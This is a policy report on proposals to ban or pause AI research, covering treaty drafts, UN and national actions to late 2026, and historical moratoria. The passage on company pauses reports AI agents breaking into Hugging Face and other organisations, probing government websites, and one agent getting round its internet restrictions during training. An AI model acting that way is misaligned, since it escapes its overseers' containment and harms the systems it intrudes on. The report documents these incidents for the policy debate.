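Article XV of the MIRI draft sets no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in making AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend, expert agreement that the methods used would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Article XV does not commit the Council to acting once these conditions are met.

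A country could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a provision common in arms treaties. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. After it left, other members could still attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

Finke examined eight arms control and environmental treaties and found that none sets conditions for ending it once its purpose has been achieved. He then compared seven ways to decide when to relax a limit on AI training. The table gives his grades for how closely each method would track the real danger and how easily governments could verify it.

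| Basis for relaxing the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None set in advance | Medium | High | The ban may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race when it arrives |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | Members may dispute whether the withdrawal is valid |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Opponents of relaxation could stage an incident |
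| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Governments may never agree to create one |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts and governments may disagree about what is enough |
| Conditions that members agree on later | Not graded | Not graded | Members may fail to agree |

Finke recommends combining several of these. An agreement between China and the NATO countries would run for five years, while a new organisation proposed conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members had not agreed on the conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. This would avoid an accidental permanent ban, but it would give a government that wanted the limits to end a reason to refuse to agree. Finke assumes a limit on computation but no ban on research. If training became three times as efficient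 each year, a training run at the same limit after five years would achieve what would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start.

He also recommends letting members leave on only four months' notice, so that they could respond before an outside country finished a leading AI data centre. The fastest construction of one took about that long. MIRI proposes a longer notice period to give the other members time to remove the departing country's chips. The right period depends on whether the greater danger comes from outside countries or from members who leave.

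### Objections and replies

The MIRI treaty would give governments tools that a dictatorship could abuse, including central control of computing and lists of researchers to watch. Scher and colleagues accept this but think that racing ahead is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also propose narrow legal powers, international control and public reporting as safeguards.

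Their comparison depends on superintelligence being close. If it is not, the treaty would create the surveillance without preventing a comparable concentration of power. International control would also be a weak safeguard, because the treaty lets each of its two leading governments veto any criticism of itself.

A ban would also delay discoveries that more capable general-purpose AI might make. MIRI replies that people could keep using existing models, and that research on medicine and other specific applications could continue. Plan A gives up less, since the economy it imagines roughly doubles every year even during the slowdown. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that people must avoid the risks if they want the benefits.

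Whether the loss is worth accepting depends mostly on the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a ban, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The survey shows that the worry is common among specialists, but it can't establish that 10% is right, because there are no past cases from which to calculate the risk.

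The feasibility objection is the hardest to answer. Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist. They propose starting with a promise by the United States and China not to be the first to attack power grids and hospitals with AI. The two governments would then exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems, warn each other before large training runs, and test inspection methods before negotiating binding limits. Each step would have some value even if the next one never happened. But the MIRI researchers also warn that a ban becomes harder to enforce as chips spread and algorithms improve, so a gradual approach could arrive too late.

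Plan A depends on a similar change of mind. One reader commented under the AI Futures Project's announcement that the plan assumes politicians will have adopted the AI safety movement's worldview by 2028. He thought an American government that alarmed might take over the AI companies, a possibility he said the scenario left out.

Enforcement could also start a war. Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, members may sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort, including those of countries that never joined, and other members should not retaliate. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one in any ordinary sense. A country outside the treaty would not have promised to accept the strike. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already do this, as when Israel and the United States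 attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and that stating the threat openly would deter violations. The threat might work against a small country, but it would be far less believable against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons.

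## What the UN, governments and AI companies did from 2023

As of early December 2026, no government or UN body appears to have banned AI research. The General Assembly has passed non-binding resolutions that mostly encourage AI, and diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing a ban on weapons that select their own targets. AI companies stopped some of their most advanced work in 2026, but they decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume.

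### Resolutions of the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, the non-binding *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States proposed it, and China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

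The UN General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI is mostly about spreading AI to poorer countries and using it for development. Members encouraged more research, including on the risks. They also called on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. They did not ask states to stop designing or developing such systems, although the resolution describes an AI system's life cycle as starting at "pre-design". The resolution does not cover military AI.

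In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance, again without a vote and again only for civilian AI. Under its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country or employer. They assess existing research and write one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can therefore report that a line of research is dangerous, but telling governments to forbid it would exceed its mandate. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's UN timeline, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

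The Global Dialogue lasts up to two days a year, and its chairs write a summary. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the first full session, in Geneva in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named four priorities there: "red lines", safety, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings.

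After the 2027 session, the Assembly will review its digital policy and may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue. Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan UN adviser who helped create both, told Stokel-Walker that they could gain stronger powers only at that review, in 2027 or 2028. Any member state could propose a resolution against AI research before then.

### The debates of September 2026

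The Security Council has discussed AI since July 2023. At its debate in September 2025, the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Many other speakers wanted formal controls on military AI, according to Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025).

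In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes a week in New York that September. The UN's scientific panel said existing safeguards were "unravelling". Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better reporting of incidents. *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) quotes Guterres's warning about "a race to the bottom on AI safety".

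Finland and Norway launched the most specific government proposal that week, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The 22 leaders who first endorsed it wanted companies to test frontier models, the most capable ones available, before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance, and bring governments together when AI systems crossed defined levels of ability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the statement is not binding and does not define those levels.

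The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. The organisers had chosen not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to the Greek technology magazine InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, hoped to bring in the United States and China later, and said he would personally like an AI body similar to the IAEA. Thirty-two states and the European Commission had backed the call by 20 November.

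Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. He asked every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Halting recursive self-improvement would ban a kind of research, but the demand came from a campaign group, and the Finnish and Norwegian organisers had chosen not to go that far.

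### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) says the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford them.

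The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Governments could use the framework to build their own national systems. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that the organisers planned no negotiated text and kept military AI off the agenda.

Guterres said he did not want to stop innovation, but that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, that would require developers to slow down whenever safety work fell behind, but the framework he described has no way to make them. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to get governments to write the framework.

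Countries without large AI companies have more influence over sales than over research. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wanted sales to depend on the buyer being able to cut off a model in an emergency. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested that companies should have to accept a set of safety principles before selling in a country's market. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that he was referring to a declaration from a meeting he had hosted in Paris on 9 November, where governments and AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and share warnings about serious incidents. Tying market access to such promises could make them harder to ignore, at least in a large market like the European Union. It would do little to stop a company that was still experimenting and had nothing to sell.

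The larger AI summits outside the UN have produced similar texts. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, backed a non-binding declaration in New Delhi that contained no concrete commitments, according to TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026).

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Once a person switches it on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Governments began discussing these weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which they had used to ban blinding lasers in 1995. Any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision.

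Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference that November, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether they should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil and six other countries proposed starting formal negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

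The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so members agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have two more years to write it and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was less satisfied, saying "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

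A ban on AI research would probably be harder to agree on than the proposed weapons rules. Those rules concern finished machines whose danger is obvious, and 163 states had backed negotiations in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Even so, a few military powers could prevent a commitment to binding rules. The delay also matters more in AI than in most fields, because at the rate of improvement that the MIRI draft treaty assumes, the computation needed for a given AI ability would fall ninefold during the two extra years of talks.

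The majority could write its own treaty outside the convention, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. A treaty banning AI research would not cover most of that research if the United States and China stayed out.

The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue exclude military AI, and its weapons talks deal with machines that select and attack targets. A defence ministry that trained a very powerful general-purpose model would therefore fall largely outside both sets of talks.

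### National laws and proposals

Several of the main AI laws exempt some research. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans certain uses, such as rating citizens by their social behaviour, and requires extra safety work on the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is in this category. Companies may still train those models, and the Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to laboratories that offer no service to the Chinese public. The Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024, the first treaty on AI written to be legally binding, generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use.

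Italy came closest to stopping an AI product outright. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about four weeks, until the company changed its privacy practices. OpenAI's research continued throughout. In October 2023 US President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP but did not require them to get permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

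In early 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on building new data centres. His reasons included job losses, harm to children and the possibility that superintelligent AI would escape human control. The proposal, which Congress has not passed, would limit future computing power but let researchers keep using existing data centres.

How much such a moratorium would delay AI depends on when it starts. In one run of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, AI that can fully automate programming arrives in 2030 if computing power keeps growing. If growth in the computing power for training and experiments stopped at the start of 2027, that AI would arrive in 2039. If growth stopped at the start of 2029, it would arrive in March 2031, because companies would already have far more chips by the time of the halt. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions.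 They also assume that growth stops completely, whereas companies could build abroad under a purely American law.

By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported a campaign by ControlAI, a non-profit group, for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. One of them, the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith, wanted Britain to champion an international agreement against building superintelligence until people knew how to contain it. Only governments can negotiate such an agreement, and the British government did not join even the milder Finnish and Norwegian call when it was launched in September 2026.

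### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The Brussels Times says it focuses mainly on self-regulation. An auditor might usefully find that a company had ignored its own safety rules, but the accord does not make any research unlawful.

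Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. MIRI's researchers propose exchanging information as one early step towards a treaty, so the talks could lead to limits later. They could equally remain a way of managing accidents while both countries continue to compete.

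### Pauses inside the companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Anthropic had made a stricter promise, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

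Accidents then led OpenAI and Anthropic to stop some work. Most of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Company | What it stopped in 2026 | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
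| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | All other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | From September, with no end date |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved, with no new date |

OpenAI gave the August dates in *Path to Astra* (2026), after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and said it had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. In July, the company had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

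News agencies gave different causes for OpenAI's September pause in training. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run had got round internet restrictions on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

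These pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work quickly when it fears for its own systems. They are weak evidence that companies would accept a general ban, because each company stopped only its own work, for reasons specific to its own models, and its rivals could continue. In 1974, by contrast, biologists asked every laboratory in their field to wait.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate its pace, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would match it. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the idea, though Stokel-Walker notes that none of the three had helped to work out the details.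 Employees of AI companies used a similar title, "Pacing the Frontier", for their own letter in 2026, but neither the essay nor the letter could by itself halt a training run.

### The case against slowing down

The American government is the most powerful opponent of a slowdown. In late September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI. People who share this view often argue that a pause would let China catch up, and Sanders said critics had called his moratorium "pro-Chinese".

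That objection is strong against an American pause that China does not join, but much weaker against a pause that binds both countries and that each can verify. But Trump has also rejected the kind of international scheme that could verify a joint pause. The remaining dispute is whether any such scheme could be trusted, and whether the danger is serious enough to try one.

AI executives disagree about a slowdown. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times. Nvidia has a financial interest in this position because a slowdown would make its chips less valuable, though that does not make its arguments wrong. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse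 AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example supports letting each company judge its own models, but it does not address cases where a company judges badly and other people are harmed.

Many developing countries have benefited little from AI so far and worry instead that they will keep missing out. Participants at Bridgetown wanted governments, companies and charities to set up regional pools of AI chips so that every country would have some computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but needed to spread faster, especially in poorer countries.

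A high compute threshold could keep small shared pools of chips legal, but a general ban on AI research would be much harder to reconcile with what these countries want. They make up most of the General Assembly, so a motion there to forbid AI research would need their votes.

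## How the imagined AI bans compare with the precedents

Few real restrictions on research look much like the imagined AI bans, and the differences are easiest to see side by side.

| Restriction | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Detection | Consequence of a breach | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1940 | Publishing fission research | Authors in American journals | Review before printing | Delay of the paper | Some papers printed in 1946 |
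| Law No. 25, 1946 | Military research, applied nuclear physics and more | Everyone in occupied Germany | Reports and inspections | Prison, or death in serious cases | With the occupation |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | National research on atomic explosives | All nations | International control of mines and plants | Penalties fixed in advance, with no veto | No end date |
| US nuclear secrecy, 1946 | Disclosing weapons information | People in the United States | Security checks | Prison or death | No end date |
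| Soviet genetics, 1948 | Research and teaching in genetics | Soviet scientists | Denunciation, party control | Dismissal | Change of leader in 1964 |
| Test bans, 1963 and 1996 | Nuclear explosions, including underground ones from 1996 | Members; 1996 treaty not in force | Sensors on land, at sea and in the air | No fixed penalty | No end date |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Making nuclear weapons | Members without them | IAEA inspections | Referral to the Security Council | No end date; members may leave |
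| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or keeping germ weapons | 190 members | No inspectors | Complaint to the Security Council | No end date; members may leave |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Two types of experiment | Biologists who agreed | None | Colleagues' disapproval | Asilomar meeting, after seven months |
| Encryption controls, to 2000 | Exporting strong encryption and, at times, information about it | People and companies in the United States | Licence applications | Prosecution | New rules in 2000 |
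| Resolution 687, 1991 | Weapons programmes, including research sites | Iraq | Inspectors with almost unlimited access | Continued sanctions | Security Council vote in 2010 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Developing, making or keeping chemical weapons | 193 members | Declarations and inspections | Loss of voting rights | No end date; members may leave |
| European biomedicine convention, 1997 | Creating embryos for research; heritable editing | 30 states | No inspectors | Penalties under national law | No end date |
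| US stem cell limit, 2001 | Federal money for newer cell lines | Scientists with federal grants | Grant review | Loss of funding | New president's policy in 2009 |
| Resolution 1540, 2004 | Weapons work by private groups, but not research | All states | Reports by governments | None set | No end date |
| UN cloning declaration, 2005 | Cloning incompatible with human dignity | Nobody | None | None | No end date |
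| Order to Iran, 2006 | Uranium enrichment, including research | Iran | IAEA inspections | Sanctions | Nuclear agreement, in 2016 |
| Biodiversity decision, 2010 | Geoengineering, except small studies | Nobody | Reports by governments | None | Adequate science |
| Ocean fertilisation amendment, 2013 | Fertilising the sea, except for research | Members that accept it; not in force | Permit applications | Penalties under national law | No end date |
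| US pathogen pause, 2014 | Federal money for making three viruses more dangerous | Scientists with federal grants | Grant review | Loss of funding | New review system in 2017 |
| Section T, 2015 | Computer models of nuclear bombs, and related equipment | Iran | IAEA, with disputed powers | Return of UN sanctions | No end date, but the agreement collapsed |
| Mirror bacteria appeal, 2024 | Building mirror bacteria | Scientists and funders who agree | None | Disapproval, loss of funding | Strong new evidence of safety |
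| Typical fictional ban | Making intelligent machines | Everyone under one government | Special police, or chance | Arrest; destruction of the machine | No planned end |
| MIRI draft | Large training runs; research on better methods | Members, though outsiders risk attack | Chip registers, inspectors, interviews, spying | Sabotage or bombing as a last resort | When Washington and Beijing agree |
| Plan A | AI that speeds up its own improvement; large-scale research for about six months | The United States, China and their companies | Licensed data centres, auditors | Action by the two governments | Superintelligence in 2040 |

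Strict inspections and broad research bans seldom occur together. Inspectors enforce the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which allow most research, while nobody inspects laboratories to check that they are observing voluntary pauses. Inspections and broad bans have been combined mainly in the restrictions that stronger powers imposed on Germany, Iraq and Iran. MIRI's researchers want the United States and China to accept a ban on a whole field of their own research, checked by foreign inspectors, which no great power has done. Plan A is less demanding and would publish new training methods. Novelists usually avoid this problem by putting everyone under one government.

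### Twelve moratoria and their purposes

Herzog and Parson compared twelve past moratoria, seven from diplomacy and five from science and technology, and found three types. Some moratoria give people time to assess a danger and learn to control it, as the recombinant DNA pause did. Others arise from a conflict of principle, in which opponents think an activity is wrong whatever its consequences. Governments also use moratoria to protect a negotiation, by agreeing not to do something tempting that would wreck the talks. They did this in Antarctica, where they set aside rival territorial claims that remain unsettled. Seven of the twelve cases fitted a single type, and five were mixtures.

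A pause to assess risk has to stop the dangerous work without stopping the research that would show how dangerous it is. This was easy with recombinant DNA, because biologists could study containment without doing the risky experiments. It is much harder with geoengineering, where a small outdoor trial differs from a full programme only in degree. AI is closer to geoengineering, because researchers have to train a larger model before they can test it.

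Better evidence may change little when people disagree on principle. The International Whaling Commission's scientists reported repeatedly that people could hunt some species without driving them to extinction. Opponents of whaling criticised the scientists' methods, and the moratorium stayed in place. An AI ban could also survive good evidence that superintelligence would be safe. Such evidence might satisfy people who want proof of safety, but it would not persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence should never be built.

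Herzog and Parson's survey is useful for designing a pause, but it can't show how often pauses work. They chose their own cases and judged the motives behind them, and they did not look at similar disputes in which nobody declared a moratorium.

### Four technologies and three possible futures

Vermeer, writing for the American research organisation RAND, compared AI with four technologies that people had already proposed as models for governing it.

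| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The "no" for dual use in genetic engineering is surprising, because the Soviet programme reportedly made antibiotic-resistant germs. Vermeer explains that the "no" reflects policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar meeting.

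Vermeer sets out three possible futures for AI instead of giving it a single set of scores. If dangerous AI needs enormous resources and specialised hardware, governments could copy parts of the nuclear system. If AI poses little risk, they could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If dangerous AI becomes cheap to build, he thinks norms shared among researchers would work better than aggressive controls, which might repeat the failure of encryption policy. The most advanced AI of 2026 fits the first future best, but AI will move towards the third if training keeps getting cheaper. MIRI's proposed research ban is meant to prevent that.

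Vermeer concluded in 2024 that a moratorium on AI research was unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, though an incident that made the public "starkly aware" of catastrophic danger might change this. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly tested this idea. No government stopped AI research in response, but the attack, though alarming, was not a catastrophe, and governments might respond differently to something worse.

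In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser use the histories of nuclear physics, biotechnology and forensic science to argue that self-policing by experts is never enough to earn public trust. In one of their examples, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, helped write the local rules for recombinant DNA research, and the city later became a biotechnology centre nicknamed "Genetown". The industry might have grown there anyway because of Harvard and MIT, but the strict rules did not drive it out, so the example is better evidence for supervising research than for banning it.

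Aidinoff and Kaiser also describe how American officials used nuclear secrecy against their critics after 1945, often denying information to the critics' lawyers on grounds of national security. Officials who decided which AI research was too dangerous to discuss would have a similar power.

### Arguments about whether a ban can stop a technology

In online debates, supporters of a long pause on AI often point to American nuclear power. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply about 56% of the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about 20%. Tighter regulation had made them slow and expensive to build, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Supporters also argue that most innovation in an industry happens in a few places, and that it doesn't simply move abroad when a government restricts it. They think it is easier to prevent an invention than to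 stop its spread, because others can copy a finished technology.

Nuclear power is a weaker precedent for an AI ban than it looks. The United States regulated reactors but never banned them, and slow growth in electricity demand also discouraged power companies from ordering them. France, and later China, built many, so regulation slowed one country's industry but did not halt the technology worldwide.

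Opponents reply that a long AI ban would need something like a worldwide police state, because better methods would eventually let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers. They add that nuclear secrecy had advantages that secrecy about AI would lack. A bomb design was hard to rediscover, censors could recognise the crucial figures, and nobody could use the design without uranium or plutonium. AI researchers publish openly and change employers often, and the same discovery may be useful or dangerous depending on who has it.

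Much of this disagreement depends on how fast training methods would improve under a ban. At the rate the MIRI draft assumes, the computation needed for a given ability falls a hundredfold in about four years. Supporters of a pause expect progress to slow sharply as money and talent leave the field. If the requirement fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, a hundredfold reduction would take about 25 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 1.2), and governments could rely on ordinary inspections for much longer. Nobody knows what the rate would be. Most past examples of worldwide restraint also cover about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about a ban meant to last for centuries.

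### Whether treaties work

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues looked for every quantitative study of whether treaties among more than two countries had worked (*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, 2022). According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 evaluations. They statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

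The evaluations measured different things, so the team converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). If a treaty appeared to cut a pollutant by 10 percentage points with a standard error of 4 points, its z-statistic would be 2.5. Chance alone would rarely produce a value above about 2. Researchers can compare z-statistics across subjects, but they also rise with the amount of data, so a high one doesn't necessarily mean the treaty did a lot of good.

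The team found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their members intended. It found no measurable effect for treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises or the sea. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harmful results, including more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic credit, knowing they would face few consequences for ignoring it.

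Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed able to improve treaties outside trade and finance. Complaint, oversight and transparency procedures made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effect, and larger negotiations tended to produce weaker results, possibly because diplomats had to weaken the text to satisfy everyone.

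These findings support a small negotiation with real penalties, like the one MIRI proposes, over a text agreed by the whole General Assembly. But in MIRI's version the United States and China could each veto action against itself, so the penalties would be weakest against the two countries that matter most. The paper's title is also harsher than its findings, because "no measurable effect" can mean that researchers lack good data or that nearly every country has joined, leaving few non-members for comparison. Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, and its members destroyed their declared stockpiles.

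Voluntary texts may have even less effect. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examines a World Health Organization code on hiring doctors and nurses from abroad. When researchers asked informed people in four rich countries about the code after 11 months and again after four years, most said both times that it had not significantly changed policy. The study cites three conditions that Hoffman and a colleague set for global health agreements: members need selfish reasons to comply, an institution has to reward compliance or punish breaches, and well-funded groups have to keep up the pressure. Campaign groups would support a General Assembly resolution against AI research, but it would lack such an institution, and governments disagree about whether compliance would serve their interests.

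### Six conditions for success

People who explain why a restriction worked tend to mention the same six conditions, and the precedents support some of them better than others.

A voluntary pause is easier when there are few actors, because researchers can see what their rivals are doing. It can still fail, as it did in 1939, when a single group in Paris ended the pause on fission papers. A treaty with inspectors can work even with many actors, as the chemical weapons treaty does across a whole industry. In AI, only a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, can afford the largest training runs, but far more people could contribute to research on methods.

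Nuclear explosions and chemical factories are hard to hide, and the treaties covering them have the best records of detection. But inspectors also have to recognise what they see, and those who first visited Iraq's main biological weapons factory did not. A ban on AI research would have the same problem. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but the chips inside may be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Small clusters and research on methods are even harder to detect.

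Research is clearly easier to stop when it has little commercial value. No company depends on mirror bacteria, and biologists paused in 1974 before recombinant DNA had any products. Still, governments have sometimes held back profitable technologies. In 1999, according to Herzog and Parson, twelve European Union governments announced that they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops until the rules were stricter. Despite pressure from large agricultural firms and exporting countries, the first approval under the new rules came only in April 2004. American farmers kept planting such crops, however, so the delay affected the European market but not the technology itself. AI has more commercial value than any of the precedents. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and governments want AI for their armed forces as well as their economies.

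The 1974 pause was narrowly defined, and scientists could tell which experiments it covered. The UN attempt to ban every kind of human cloning shows how a wide definition can reduce support. But narrow rules are easier to get round, and a precise limit on computation weakens as methods improve. MIRI's rule against research that would greatly improve general abilities would not go out of date in this way, but it is much vaguer. An AI ban can therefore be narrow and clear only if it covers training and leaves research alone.

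Most of the lasting treaties exempt research, either explicitly or by omission. The exemption made it easier for governments to join, because their scientists lost little, but it also allowed defensive work on germs that looks much like offensive work. An exemption is harder to write for AI than for most weapons because an AI experiment often produces a finished model, so exempting all experiments would defeat the ban. The MIRI draft and Plan A allow some research, but neither can give AI researchers the freedom that the chemical treaty gives chemists.

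A clear end matters most when people badly want to do the forbidden work. The biologists of 1974 knew that a meeting was coming within months. The weapons treaties have lasted for decades without an end date, and few of their members openly want one. An end that depends on officials finishing a task is unreliable. When the United States stopped funding some virus research in 2014, officials expected the review to take about a year, but the pause lasted 38 months. The Antarctic mining ban is more cautious. Herzog and Parson explain that a proposal to lift it starts a further five-year delay, so that governments can negotiate rules before anyone mines. An AI ban could use any of these arrangements. Plan A has a target date of 2040, while the MIRI draft has none and could look permanent to the companies and researchers it restricts.

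### The case that a ban could work, and the case that it would fail

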